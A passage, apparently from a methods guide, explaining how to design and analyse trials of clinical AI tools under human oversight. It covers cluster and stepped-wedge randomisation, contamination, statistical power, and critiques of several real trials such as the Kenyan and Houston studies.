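The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI arm. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the improvement may partly reflect copied text. In a separate review of 1,000 red alerts, the panel considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel found their response justified in only 28%. If officers left much good advice unused, the trial may understate what the AI could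 have achieved.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw odds ratio is (102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560), or 1.08, which slightly favours the officers without AI. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the officers with AI. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two arms drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the arm without AI, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585.

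An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Clinic A has sicker patients than Clinic B, and the AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The AI arm does worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

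The Kenyan analysis did something similar with a statistical model that gave each clinic and each officer a separate baseline rate of failure. Such a model also gives each of a busy officer's patients less weight, so one officer with many patients and many failures can affect an arm's raw failure rate more than the adjusted result. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, add that one of the two kinds of odds ratio measures the effect among patients of the same officer, and the other measures the effect across the whole population. The two differ little when only 2% of treatments fail, and the distinction could not by itself move a ratio from one side of 1 to the other.

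The adjusted result is more trustworthy, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because it ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the model moves each clinic's estimate partway towards the overall average.

Better randomisation could have avoided much of the problem. The trial's statistician assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the two arms almost equal in size but left large differences within clinics. With only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily put the busiest in the same arm. Hemming and Taljaard recommend balancing the assignment on characteristics such as a cluster's location, size and results before the trial, and adjusting for them in the analysis. In Kenya, this could have meant randomising officers separately within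 each clinic.

### Leaks and exclusions

Patients do not always stay with one worker. Of the 10,591 patients in Kenya who agreed to take part, 306 saw officers from both arms, because of shift changes, follow-up reviews or their own preferences. The researchers excluded them, along with 570 patients whose officers had not consented to the study and 13 whose records they could not find. They later dropped another 254 who had seen more than one officer from the same arm, and 101 who withdrew or could not be reached.

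These exclusions weaken the article's claim that its main analysis is intention-to-treat. According to its methods section, patients treated by an officer from the wrong arm stay in that analysis, but the flow chart shows that the 306 were excluded before it. People who need a second officer may well have more complicated problems and a higher risk of treatment failure. The two groups who saw several officers contained 560 patients, while the entire result depends on 196 treatment failures. A rule fixed in advance, such as counting every patient in the arm of the first officer they saw, would have kept them in the analysis.

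A configuration error also temporarily switched the AI on for some control officers, causing 45 protocol violations. These probably mattered little, as they affected about 1% of visits in the control arm. A second analysis that left out 33 control patients gave the same odds ratio. Officers from both arms worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, but the researchers could not measure how much of the AI's advice spread that way.

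Hemming and Taljaard worry more about recruitment. When researchers randomise cases, they can enrol each patient before anyone knows the patient's arm. In a cluster trial, they often assign the clusters first, and staff who know the assignment may then invite different kinds of patients in each arm. *Contamination* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2021) discusses a Ugandan trial that randomised six health facilities to test a drug against bleeding after home births. The arms differed in how many women they recruited and in how many of the women had HIV or anaemia. Contamination usually makes an effect look smaller, but recruitment bias can push a result in either direction. In Kenya, patients did not know their officer's arm, and their ages and diagnoses were similar in both arms, which is reassuring, although nobody assigned patients to officers at random.

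### How large a trial would have been enough

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The Kenyan researchers planned for 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation, before any allowance for clustering, is:

cases per arm = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

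The constant 7.84 corresponds to 80% power and the conventional 5% significance level. The formula gives about 2,300 patients per arm. Multiplying by the planned design effect of 1.5 and allowing for the loss of one patient in ten raises this to about 3,900, or 7,700 in total. The target of 9,000 left a margin of about 1,300 patients.

The sample-size calculation assumed that treatment would fail for 2% of control patients, and it failed for 2.0%, although Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated and that this limited the trial's precision. The larger problem was that they had hoped the AI would prevent half of all failures. The adjusted results suggest about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is the true effect, a trial would need roughly 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the same design effect.

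Modest effects on the most serious outcomes are far harder to detect. Only 14 patients in the AI arm and 17 in the other went to hospital or died. A trial would need about 55,000 patients per arm to detect a fall from four such events per 1,000 patients to three, even before allowing for clustering. The trial's sponsor asked two outside academics whether a larger trial could measure these events, and they also concluded that detecting modest differences would require more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000. At 91 patients per officer, a trial of 100,000 patients would need about 1,100 officers. The sponsor and researchers decided not to extend the trial.

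Part of the difficulty is that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, noted in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Better decisions can therefore change few outcomes, so the result is stronger evidence against a large short-term benefit in these clinics than against a small one.

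### What goes wrong with few workplaces

Randomising workplaces reduces the effective sample size even more. The British trial had 10,182 patients, more than the Kenyan one, but only 19 practices. The researchers assumed a ρ of 0.01 when planning the trial. At that value, an average of 536 patients per practice gives a design effect of 6.4, so the trial had the statistical power of one with about 1,600 independent patients.

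The adjusted results were unstable as well. Practices with the software referred 4.3% of patients to a specialist for routine care and the others referred 6.4%, yet the adjusted odds ratio of 1.85 (confidence interval 0.22 to 15.5) suggested that the software increased referrals. The same reversal appeared, with an odds ratio of 3.55, when the researchers compared only the patients for whom clinicians had used the software with those in the other arm. Hill and colleagues attributed that result to the small number of practices and the rarity of referrals, and advised readers not to interpret it. The same caution applies to the 1.85, because the disagreement between raw and adjusted results mainly indicates that the model had too little data.

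Clinicians in the practices that received the software used it for 8.6% of eligible patients. The main comparison therefore counted poor care in the software arm only at visits where someone had opened the software. By that measure, 2 of 60 sampled patients received poor care, compared with 15 of 60 in the other arm. When the researchers counted every visit, the number in the software arm rose from 2 to 8, and the evidence of a difference was borderline. Because clinicians chose when to open the software, the main comparison could still be biased even though practices were assigned at random.

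With very few clusters, a trial's result may not be statistically significant even if every cluster with the AI does better than every cluster without it. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if the AI had no effect, random assignment would put the three best-performing hospitals in the same group in 2 of those 20 divisions, or 10% of the time. With eight hospitals there are 70 divisions, and the figure falls to 3%. A trial therefore needs at least four clusters per arm to reach significance at the 5% level, and Hemming and Taljaard advise special corrections in any trial with fewer than about 40 clusters in total. Without those corrections, the analysis doesn't fully account for the uncertainty in its estimate of the differences between clusters, and it finds effects too often.

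Underestimating ρ also reduces power more when a trial has few clusters. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which researchers plan for 80% power assuming a ρ of 0.005, but the true value is 0.01. Power falls to 70.8% with five clusters per arm and to 77.7% with 20. Unequal cluster sizes can reduce power further. *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials* found that they could raise the number of clusters needed by as much as 64%, but in many hospital systems the number is already fixed.

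Running a trial for longer cannot make up for a shortage of sites. To detect whether an AI raises diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 85%, a hospital group needs about 900 independent cases per arm. If ρ is 0.05, ten hospitals can never provide the equivalent of more than 200 independent cases in total, however long the trial runs. Measuring each hospital's accuracy before the trial helps, because the analysis can then adjust for some of the lasting differences between hospitals.

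### Choosing the unit

Fear of contamination is a common reason for randomising clusters, but a trial that randomises cases can often tolerate a good deal of it. If a share *w* of the AI's benefit reaches the human-alone arm, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − *w* of its true size, and the trial needs 1/(1 − *w*)² times as many cases to detect it. A cluster trial needs more cases by the design effect. Hemming and colleagues show in *Contamination* that the two designs need equally many cases when:

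*w* = 1 − 1/√(design effect)

With a design effect of 1.9, this gives 27%. By this measure, the Kenyan researchers could have used fewer patients by randomising them individually, unless more than about a quarter of the AI's benefit had reached the control patients. With a design effect of 5.5, the threshold would have been 57%. Contamination would still have made a trial that randomised patients underestimate the uplift, and the formula strictly applies only to outcomes measured on a continuous scale. The formula also assumes that contamination can only help the comparison group, but in a trial of oversight, people who have grown used to the AI may become less careful without it.

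Trials can also randomise units between the case and the worker. A Dutch surgical trial, *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, randomises days at each hospital, so that a team gives every patient the same kind of care on a given day. Overseers could likewise switch configurations by day. They would not have to change their routine with every case, although they would still carry habits over from one day to the next.

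A reasonable rule is to randomise the smallest unit that can stay in one configuration without much affecting the other arm. Cases are suitable if the software can show or hide the AI's output for each one and seeing it once changes little about how people handle the next case. Workers are a better choice if they are likely to learn from the AI or come to depend on it. Randomising whole workplaces is justified only when staff must share the system, when the AI changes a common queue or budget, or when colleagues would pass on so much that comparing arms within one building would be uninformative. An organisation with six hospitals should try hard to randomise clinicians within each hospital. If it can only switch the AI on for a whole hospital at a time, comparing two parallel arms of three hospitals will not give a reliable answer.

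## How does a stepped-wedge rollout work, and when does it mislead?

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the AI, and they switch to it one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. An organisation that can only switch the AI on for a whole hospital at a time can learn more this way, because it can compare each hospital with itself as well as with the others. Many organisations already install software in stages because a training team can only be in one place at a time, so randomising the order adds little work. Staff often consider this design fairer than a trial in which some hospitals never get the AI.

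A stepped-wedge rollout can mislead when other things change while the hospitals are switching. The table shows an invented trial, in four emergency departments, of an AI that has no effect on waiting times. Waiting times start at 60 minutes and fall by three minutes per period at all four, because the hospitals are hiring more nurses.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
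| Hospital A | 60 | 57 (AI) | 54 (AI) | 51 (AI) | 48 (AI) |
| Hospital B | 60 | 57 | 54 (AI) | 51 (AI) | 48 (AI) |
| Hospital C | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 (AI) | 48 (AI) |
| Hospital D | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 48 (AI) |

The AI saves no time, yet the ten cells with it average 51 minutes and the ten without it average 57. This six-minute difference arises because most of the AI cells come late in the trial, when waits are shorter. Comparing each hospital with its own past increases the error to 7.5 minutes. Hospital A's average wait falls from 60 minutes to 52.5, hospital B's falls from 58.5 to 51, and the other two hospitals' averages fall by the same amount.

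Comparing hospitals within the same period removes the false gain. In period 2, patients wait 57 minutes both in hospital A, which has the AI, and in the three hospitals without it. Periods 3 and 4 also show no difference. This comparison isn't possible in period 1, when no hospital has the AI, or in period 5, when all of them do, but those periods help to show how the hospitals differ from one another.

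### The standard model

Statisticians commonly analyse these trials with a model that Hussey and Hughes published in 2007:

outcome = calendar-period effect + AI effect + hospital effect + error

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = βⱼ + δ*X*ᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here *Y*ᵢⱼₖ is the outcome of patient *k* in hospital *i* during period *j*. βⱼ is the average outcome in period *j* without the AI, so it captures the fall from 60 minutes to 48. *X*ᵢⱼ equals 1 if the hospital has the AI in that period and 0 otherwise, and δ is the effect of the AI, which the trial is meant to estimate. αᵢ is the lasting difference between hospital *i* and the average hospital, and εᵢⱼₖ is whatever else makes one patient's wait longer than another's.

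*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) derives this model's formula for estimating δ. The estimate is a weighted sum of each hospital's average outcome in each period. For four hospitals, the formula gives the weights below if lasting differences between hospitals account for half of the variation in those averages, as they would with an intracluster correlation of 0.05 and 19 patients per hospital in each period.

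| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | −0.15 | 0.30 (AI) | 0.15 (AI) | 0 (AI) | −0.15 (AI) |
| Hospital B | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.25 (AI) | 0.10 (AI) | −0.05 (AI) |
| Hospital C | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.20 (AI) | 0.05 (AI) |
| Hospital D | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 (AI) |

The weights in each column add up to zero, so any change that affects all four hospitals equally in a period cancels out. This removes the three-minute trend, but only if the hospitals share it. If hospital A appoints an excellent new head of emergency care in period 2 and the others don't, the model's estimate of the AI's effect will include the resulting improvement. With only four hospitals, one such coincidence can determine the result.

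### Effects that grow or fade with use

The model also assumes that the AI has its full effect immediately and keeps it. But the effect may depend on exposure time (how long a hospital has had the AI), as distinct from calendar time (how long the trial has been running). Staff may need months to learn when the AI is reliable, or they may check its output carefully at first and later stop.

The bottom-right corner of the weights table shows why this causes trouble. In period 5, the model gives a positive weight to hospital D, which has just switched, and a negative weight to hospital A, which has had the AI for four periods. Hospital A therefore serves as a comparison group despite having the AI. This doesn't bias the estimate if the AI's effect is constant, because the effect is then the same in both hospitals. But if staff in hospital A have learned to use the AI well and those in hospital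 D have not, hospital D looks worse, and the difference lowers the model's estimate of the AI's benefit.

The weights, summed by length of exposure, are 0.9 for the first period of use, 0.3 for the second, −0.05 for the third and −0.15 for the fourth. The next table applies these totals to four invented patterns of effects. The outcome is now the accuracy of staff decisions, and each effect is a change in percentage points.

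| Pattern | Effect after 1, 2, 3 and 4 periods of use | True average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staff learn slowly | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 2.25 | −1.05 |
| Vigilance fades | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Benefit turns into harm | 4, 0, −4, −8 | −2 | 5 |

When staff learn slowly, an AI that never does harm appears to reduce accuracy. When vigilance fades, the estimate is higher than the true effect in any period, including the first. In the last row, the result would support adopting an arrangement that makes decisions worse on average and is still deteriorating when the trial ends. Enrolling more patients wouldn't correct these errors, because the estimate converges to these values as the number of patients grows with the weights held fixed.

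Real trials show the same problem. Kenny and colleagues reanalysed an Australian trial that withdrew weekend health services from 12 hospital wards. The constant-effect model estimated that this increased length of stay by about 12%, while a model that let the effect vary with exposure time estimated about 26%. In a Washington State trial, health services offered treatment to the sexual partners of infected patients without first examining the partners. The same change of model moved the estimated odds ratio for infection from 0.95, a slight benefit, to 1.17, a slight harm, although both estimates were compatible with no effect.

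The more flexible model estimates a separate effect for each length of exposure and then averages them with equal weights. It makes no assumption about whether the effect grows or fades, but it is less precise. In the Australian trial, its 95% confidence interval ran from 14% to 39%, compared with 5% to 19% under the constant-effect model. Long-term effects are especially hard to estimate. In the four-hospital trial, only hospital A is observed after four periods of use, so the estimate for that length of exposure also reflects anything unusual about hospital A. Continuing to collect data after the last hospital has switched helps, because hospital B then reaches its fourth period too. Researchers can also assume that the effect levels off after a certain time, which narrows the interval but introduces bias if they are wrong.

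Hughes, one of the two statisticians behind the original model, now warns against using it carelessly. In the slides for *Be Careful What You Ask For*, he advises researchers to decide what they mean by the treatment effect before they choose a model. For human oversight, the average effect over the first year may be very different from the effect at the end of that year, and an organisation that plans to keep the AI should care more about the effect at the end.

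### When the AI itself changes

Learning and fading vigilance depend on when each hospital started using the AI. An update to the AI usually depends on the calendar, because the vendor changes the software everywhere on the same day. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024) showed in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* that the constant-effect model works much better when effects change with the calendar. In the four-hospital trial, it weights the effects in periods 2, 3 and 4 by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose the AI raises accuracy by two points until an update in period 4 doubles the gain. The model's estimate is 2.6 points, close to the true average of 2.7 over those periods.

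All four hospitals have the AI by period 5, so if it were updated then, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the new version or from something else that happened at the same time.

The model that lets effects vary with exposure time can also mislead. Lee and colleagues simulated trials with 18 clusters and ten periods in which the benefit shrank with calendar time but never became harmful. The exposure-time model estimated a negative effect on average, even though the true average was clearly positive. Using a calendar-time model when the effect depends on exposure time also produced the wrong sign. Researchers therefore need to know which kind of change to expect, and with AI they may well face both, a case Lee and colleagues did not analyze. In a rollout with one hospital per step, no two hospitals using the AI in the same period have used it for the same length of time, so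 separating the two kinds of change requires assumptions about how they combine.

Giving each hospital the update a fixed time after installation doesn't solve the problem. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers trials that add a second intervention one period after the first. If effects vary with exposure time, the data show only the sum of the older intervention's later effect and the newer one's early effect. A hospital that improved after the update might have improved anyway as its staff gained experience.

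The simplest protection is to freeze the AI during the trial, but the result then applies to a version that may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Hospitals that buy AI as a service may not have the choice. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a tool that its vendor could change without notice. Their team tracked daily measures of use and documentation, tested for sudden shifts over rolling two-week windows, and investigated any it found. This can catch an abrupt change, but a slow one could be mistaken for staff learning to use the tool.

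### The Houston stroke trial

Four stroke centres in the Houston area used a stepped-wedge trial to test software that detects blocked arteries in the brain. When a clot blocks a large artery, doctors can often remove it with a thrombectomy, in which they guide a thin tube through the blood vessels to the clot. Patients do better the sooner this happens. The software, made by Viz.ai, analyses a scan of the arteries and alerts the stroke team through a phone app, on average within five minutes. The team can also use the app to view the images and message one another, but doctors still decide whom to treat.

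*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured door-to-groin time, the time from a patient's arrival to the start of the procedure. Hospitals constantly try to shorten it, partly because their certification as stroke centres depends on it. In a simple before-and-after study, the results of these other efforts would be attributed to the software, so the researchers wanted a staged rollout.

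The trial ran from January 2021 to February 2022. No hospital received alerts for the first four months, and then the alerts were switched on at one hospital at a time. Of the 243 patients, 140 counted as treated before their hospital's switch and 103 after it. The median door-to-groin time was 100 minutes before and 88 minutes after. In the main analysis, which adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the estimated reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of the reduction came between the brain scan and the procedure, where one would expect an alert based on the scan to help.

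The researchers chose the design to deal with trends over time, but they left calendar time out of their main model. That model compared patients before and after the switch within each hospital, the same kind of comparison that produced the false gain of 7.5 minutes. They added the number of months since the start only in a sensitivity analysis. This barely changed the estimate, which became 11.3 minutes, but it widened the interval to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. The data are therefore compatible with almost no saving once the analysis allows for a trend. If the analysis modeled the trend as a single straight line, as the description suggests, it would also have missed any change that wasn't steady.

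Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also looked for a trend among patients treated before the switch and found a fall of 0.007 minutes per day (p = 0.80). This is weak evidence against an underlying trend, because those two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.028 minutes per day. An underlying improvement of about 25 minutes over the 14 months would also fit the data.

The order was only partly random, because the researchers put the large academic hospital last to give its many trainees more time to prepare. The other three could switch in only six orders, so even if the AI had no effect, the order most favourable to it would come up one time in six. The reported p-value of less than 0.01 therefore relies on the statistical model's assumptions about how hospitals and patients vary. Fixing the academic hospital's place would matter most if it was improving at a different rate from the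 others.

The trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy. If the alerts led doctors to treat people whose blocked arteries they would otherwise have missed, those people entered the trial only after the switch. Before the switch, 21% of patients had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, compared with 13% afterwards, and the later patients had slightly less visible brain damage on their first scan. The carotid difference could be due to chance or to a change in who received treatment.

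Deaths raise the same suspicion. Before the switch, 44 of 140 patients died (31%), and afterwards 13 of 103 did (13%). For the software to have caused this, an 11-minute saving would have had to prevent about one death for every five patients treated, which is very unlikely. The researchers thought the saving was too small to produce a detectable improvement in disability in a trial of this size, and they found none. They suggest that fewer carotid blockages and fewer serious brain haemorrhages may have contributed to the lower death rate. If the later patients were healthier or had simpler strokes, doctors may also have been able to start their procedures sooner, in which case the software didn't produce all of the 11-minute saving.

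The hospitals began sending scans to the software at the start of the trial but received no alerts until their turn came, much as in shadow mode. If they were sending scans reliably before the switch, the trial could have followed every patient whose scan the software flagged, treated or not, to get a comparison that didn't depend on the doctors' decisions.

The software plausibly saved several minutes, but the trial's evidence for this is weaker than its main result suggests. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the messaging. A group chat without AI might have brought the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the scanner team together just as fast.

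### Who enters the trial in each phase

The Houston study at least kept staff from biasing the result by inviting different patients before and after the switch, because an ethics board had waived patient consent. This bias is a common risk in staged rollouts, since in many of them the same people recruit in both phases and know whether the AI is on. A doctor who is keen on the AI might save her most difficult cases until it arrives, which would make the AI look worse.

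Yakimova, Wiggins and colleagues (2025), in *Role of recruitment bias in stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 64 stepped-wedge trials published in 2023. They rated 35 of them (55%) at high risk of recruitment bias and only nine (14%) at low risk. In 21 trials, staff who knew the allocation recruited participants after randomisation. The reviewers considered the risk comparable to that in other cluster trials. Where possible, researchers can avoid the problem by taking every eligible case from routine records.

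*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a current Brazilian trial of LuAna, software that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce. Nine cities switch from unaided to AI-assisted reading at monthly steps. The doctors upload the X-rays themselves, often by photographing a film against a light box, and they know whether they will get the AI's opinion. If they upload more puzzling X-rays once the AI's opinion is available, their accuracy will seem to fall.

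The design otherwise addresses several weaknesses of the Houston trial. The developers have locked the AI, so no update can affect the results. The planned statistical model includes both calendar time and time since each city switched. Two chest radiologists, who see neither the doctor's reading nor the AI's, establish the correct answer for every X-ray, and a third settles disagreements.

After the switch, doctors first record their own reading, then see the AI's output and may revise their answer. This gives an unaided and an aided reading of each X-ray, the paired data described earlier. The doctors' first readings can also be compared with their readings from before the switch. Higher accuracy may mean they are learning from the AI, while lower accuracy may mean they are making less effort because they rely on the second look.

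Bueno da Silva and colleagues need to specify which moment or average counts as their main result, because a model with one term for the AI and another for time since the switch can make the AI term describe the effect on the first day. They hope to raise the share of correctly labelled X-rays from 67% to 77%, and their sample size assumes an intracluster correlation of 0.001 to 0.003, well below the usual range. Doctors see the AI's output only after deciding how to manage the patient, so the trial mainly tests whether they read X-rays better and provides little evidence about whether patients receive better treatment. The researchers expected to finish collecting data in September 2026 and to publish by January 2027.

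### What completed trials have found

At UW Health in Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann studied an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. They randomised 66 practitioners, rather than whole clinics, to start using it in one of three waves. Their statistical model included a separate effect for each period and each practitioner. This mattered because the practitioners in the last wave, who spent the longest without the scribe, began with lower professional fulfilment and more burnout than the others. Simply comparing all answers given with and without the scribe would therefore have made it look better than it was.

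The share of practitioners with high professional fulfilment rose from 26% to 42%, but Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the trial found only a modest increase that was not statistically significant. Work exhaustion did fall, and practitioners spent about 22 minutes less per day on documentation. Afshar and Baumann found little sign that the effects on well-being changed over time. The main outcomes measured practitioners' well-being, so they don't show how well practitioners caught errors in the drafts.

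At the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, an algorithm ranked hospital patients who preferred a language other than English by the complexity of their medical needs. Language staff then messaged the nurses of high-ranking patients to suggest an in-person interpreter. *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* (Barwise, Strechen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that introduced this system in stages across 35 inpatient units, with 749 admissions before the switch and 672 after it. Patients did not get an interpreter any sooner after the switch. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups received one, was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.29). That interval includes both a useful improvement of a fifth and a similar deterioration. The trial tested the ranking and the messages together, so either a bad ranking or a good one that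 busy nurses ignored could explain the result.

A Korean trial will be a closer parallel to Houston. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes how four hospitals are introducing an AI that warns staff when a patient may be about to have a cardiac arrest. All four had switched to using it by the end of March 2026, and the researchers plan to submit their first results in 2027. With so few hospitals, the analysis will again rely heavily on the assumption that they share the same trend.

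### Choosing between staged and parallel trials

The main alternative is a parallel cluster trial with a baseline period. All hospitals first collect data without the AI, so that the analysis can adjust for lasting differences between them. A randomly chosen half then start using the AI on the same day, while the rest continue without it and can receive it when the trial ends.

When all the hospitals in the AI arm switch together, exposure time and calendar time advance together. After six months, researchers can compare hospitals that have had the AI for six months with hospitals that still don't have it, and they never use one hospital with the AI as the comparison for another. If vigilance fades, the difference between the arms shrinks. The trial can't separate fading vigilance from the effect of an update to the AI, but it measures their combined effect correctly. In a stepped-wedge trial,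 fewer and fewer hospitals are left for comparison just as the long-term effects begin to appear.

A stepped-wedge trial can need fewer clusters than a parallel one, but the time it takes to install the AI can remove much of that advantage. Watson and Hooper (2025), in *Grand rounds in methodology*, calculated the power of several staged designs for six hospitals with 20 patients each per period. The figures below assume a constant effect of 0.35 standard deviations. During an installation period, a hospital is training its staff and provides no usable data.

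| Design | Power if ρ = 0.05 | Power if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped wedge, instant switch | 80% | 91% |
| Stepped wedge with installation periods | 66% | 78% |
| Stepped wedge with long installation periods | 49% | 60% |
| Hybrid with installation periods | 79% | 93% |
| Hybrid without the first and last periods | 68% | 86% |
| Staircase | 59% | 67% |
| Staircase with more periods before and after the switch | 70% | 86% |

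Installation periods reduce power because they leave fewer periods in which some hospitals have the AI and others don't. The hybrid design recovers most of the lost power. One hospital installs the AI just before the trial, another waits until just after it, and the others switch in stages during it. Every period then includes hospitals with and without the AI. The design also helps in studying oversight because one hospital without the AI remains available for comparison until the end, although a single hospital is a weak basis for conclusions about long-term effects.

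In a staircase trial, each hospital collects data only shortly before and after its own switch. This suits trials in which outcomes are expensive to measure, such as when a panel of specialists has to review each case. Watson and Hooper note that the design focuses on the effect immediately after the switch, so it is a poor choice for studying whether overseers stay alert. Batched designs, such as LuAna's, divide the hospitals into groups and randomise each group when it is ready, so a trial can begin before every site has signed up. The analysis has to adjust for the batch.

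If staff can go back to working without the AI, hospitals can also alternate between periods with and without it. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a British trial in which emergency departments and minor injury units switch a fracture-detection tool on and off every month for six months. Each site provides several comparisons instead of one, and long-run trends affect the results less. The months without the AI are a fair comparison only if using it has not changed how staff read X-rays without it.

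A parallel trial with a baseline should be the first choice when an organisation has enough hospitals and can equip half of them at once, particularly if it wants to know whether oversight still works once the novelty wears off. Watson and Hooper point out that promising every hospital the AI eventually is no reason to prefer a stepped wedge, since the waiting half of a parallel trial can have it afterwards. A stepped wedge makes more sense when installation has to be gradual, the AI stays the same, and its effect is likely to settle quickly.

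Having very few hospitals is another reason to stage the rollout. Six hospitals can switch one at a time in 720 different orders, whereas a parallel trial can split them into two equal groups in only 20 ways, so randomisation has many more ways to separate the rollout from whatever else is happening in each hospital. A group of six that must install the AI one hospital at a time would do well to use the hybrid design, fix the software version, include calendar time in the main analysis, and choose in advance the length of exposure that matters most. If that length is a year, at least one hospital has to go without the AI for the full year.

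## What happens when the comparison group is exposed to the AI?

A hospital that gives an AI to half of its clinicians can't easily keep the other half from being influenced by it. Researchers call this contamination, and it means that people in the human-alone arm are no longer really working alone. Colleagues pass on what the AI told them. Clinicians who work with the AI on some days and without it on others carry over habits from the days they use it. Someone without access to the hospital's tool can open a public chatbot on her phone. Clinicians who like the AI may refuse to work without it, and long use may have changed how well they manage on their own.

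Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of language models. One expected far more cheating by control participants than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. According to the interviews, short, tightly controlled trials keep the control group from using the AI, but they look less like ordinary work than long trials in real workplaces, where the control group has more chances to be exposed to it.

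### What leaked help costs

If a share *c* of the cases in the human-alone arm gets the AI's full benefit, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − *c* of its true size, and the trial needs 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many cases to keep the same power. For example, suppose an AI raises accuracy from 80% to 85% and *c* is 0.2. The comparison group's accuracy rises to 81%, so the measured difference is four points instead of five, and the trial needs about 1,400 cases per arm instead of 900. The larger sample restores the trial's power, but the estimated effect is still four points.

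People in the AI arm who ignore the AI also dilute the result. If a share *u* of the AI arm and a share *c* of the comparison group use the AI, and everyone who uses it benefits equally, the measured difference is (*u* − *c*) times the true effect.

### Unauthorised use

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people in their comparison group secretly used AI. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. A random half could use an AI assistant built into the page. The researchers told everyone not to leave the page, showed a warning to those who did, and saved each answer every minute.

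Despite the warnings, 31% of the comparison group left the page during the task. The researchers searched these participants' answers for emojis, bullet points and fragments of chatbot conversation, and found direct evidence of AI use in 6% of the comparison group. They suspected another 7% because their text grew as abruptly between two snapshots as that of people using the built-in assistant. Counting both groups, *c* is about 0.13. In the AI arm, 84% used the assistant, so the measured difference was about 0.71 times what full compliance would have produced, and the trial needed about twice as many participants. Nonuse of the assistant in the AI arm reduced the difference slightly more than AI use in the comparison group did.

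The 13% could be wrong in either direction. Participants could have cheated undetected by consulting a phone, which didn't require leaving the page, or by retyping a chatbot's answer bit by bit, which would have produced no sudden jump. But someone who drafted an answer in a word processor and pasted it in would have appeared to be cheating.

Researchers can correct for the dilution if they estimate unauthorised use. Access to the assistant raised less educated participants' scores by 1.24 standard deviations and their rate of AI use by 70 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that using the AI raised scores by about 1.8 standard deviations among those who used it only because they were given access. This assumes that assignment affected scores only through AI use. If the estimate of unauthorised use (*c*) is too low, the corrected effect will be too small.

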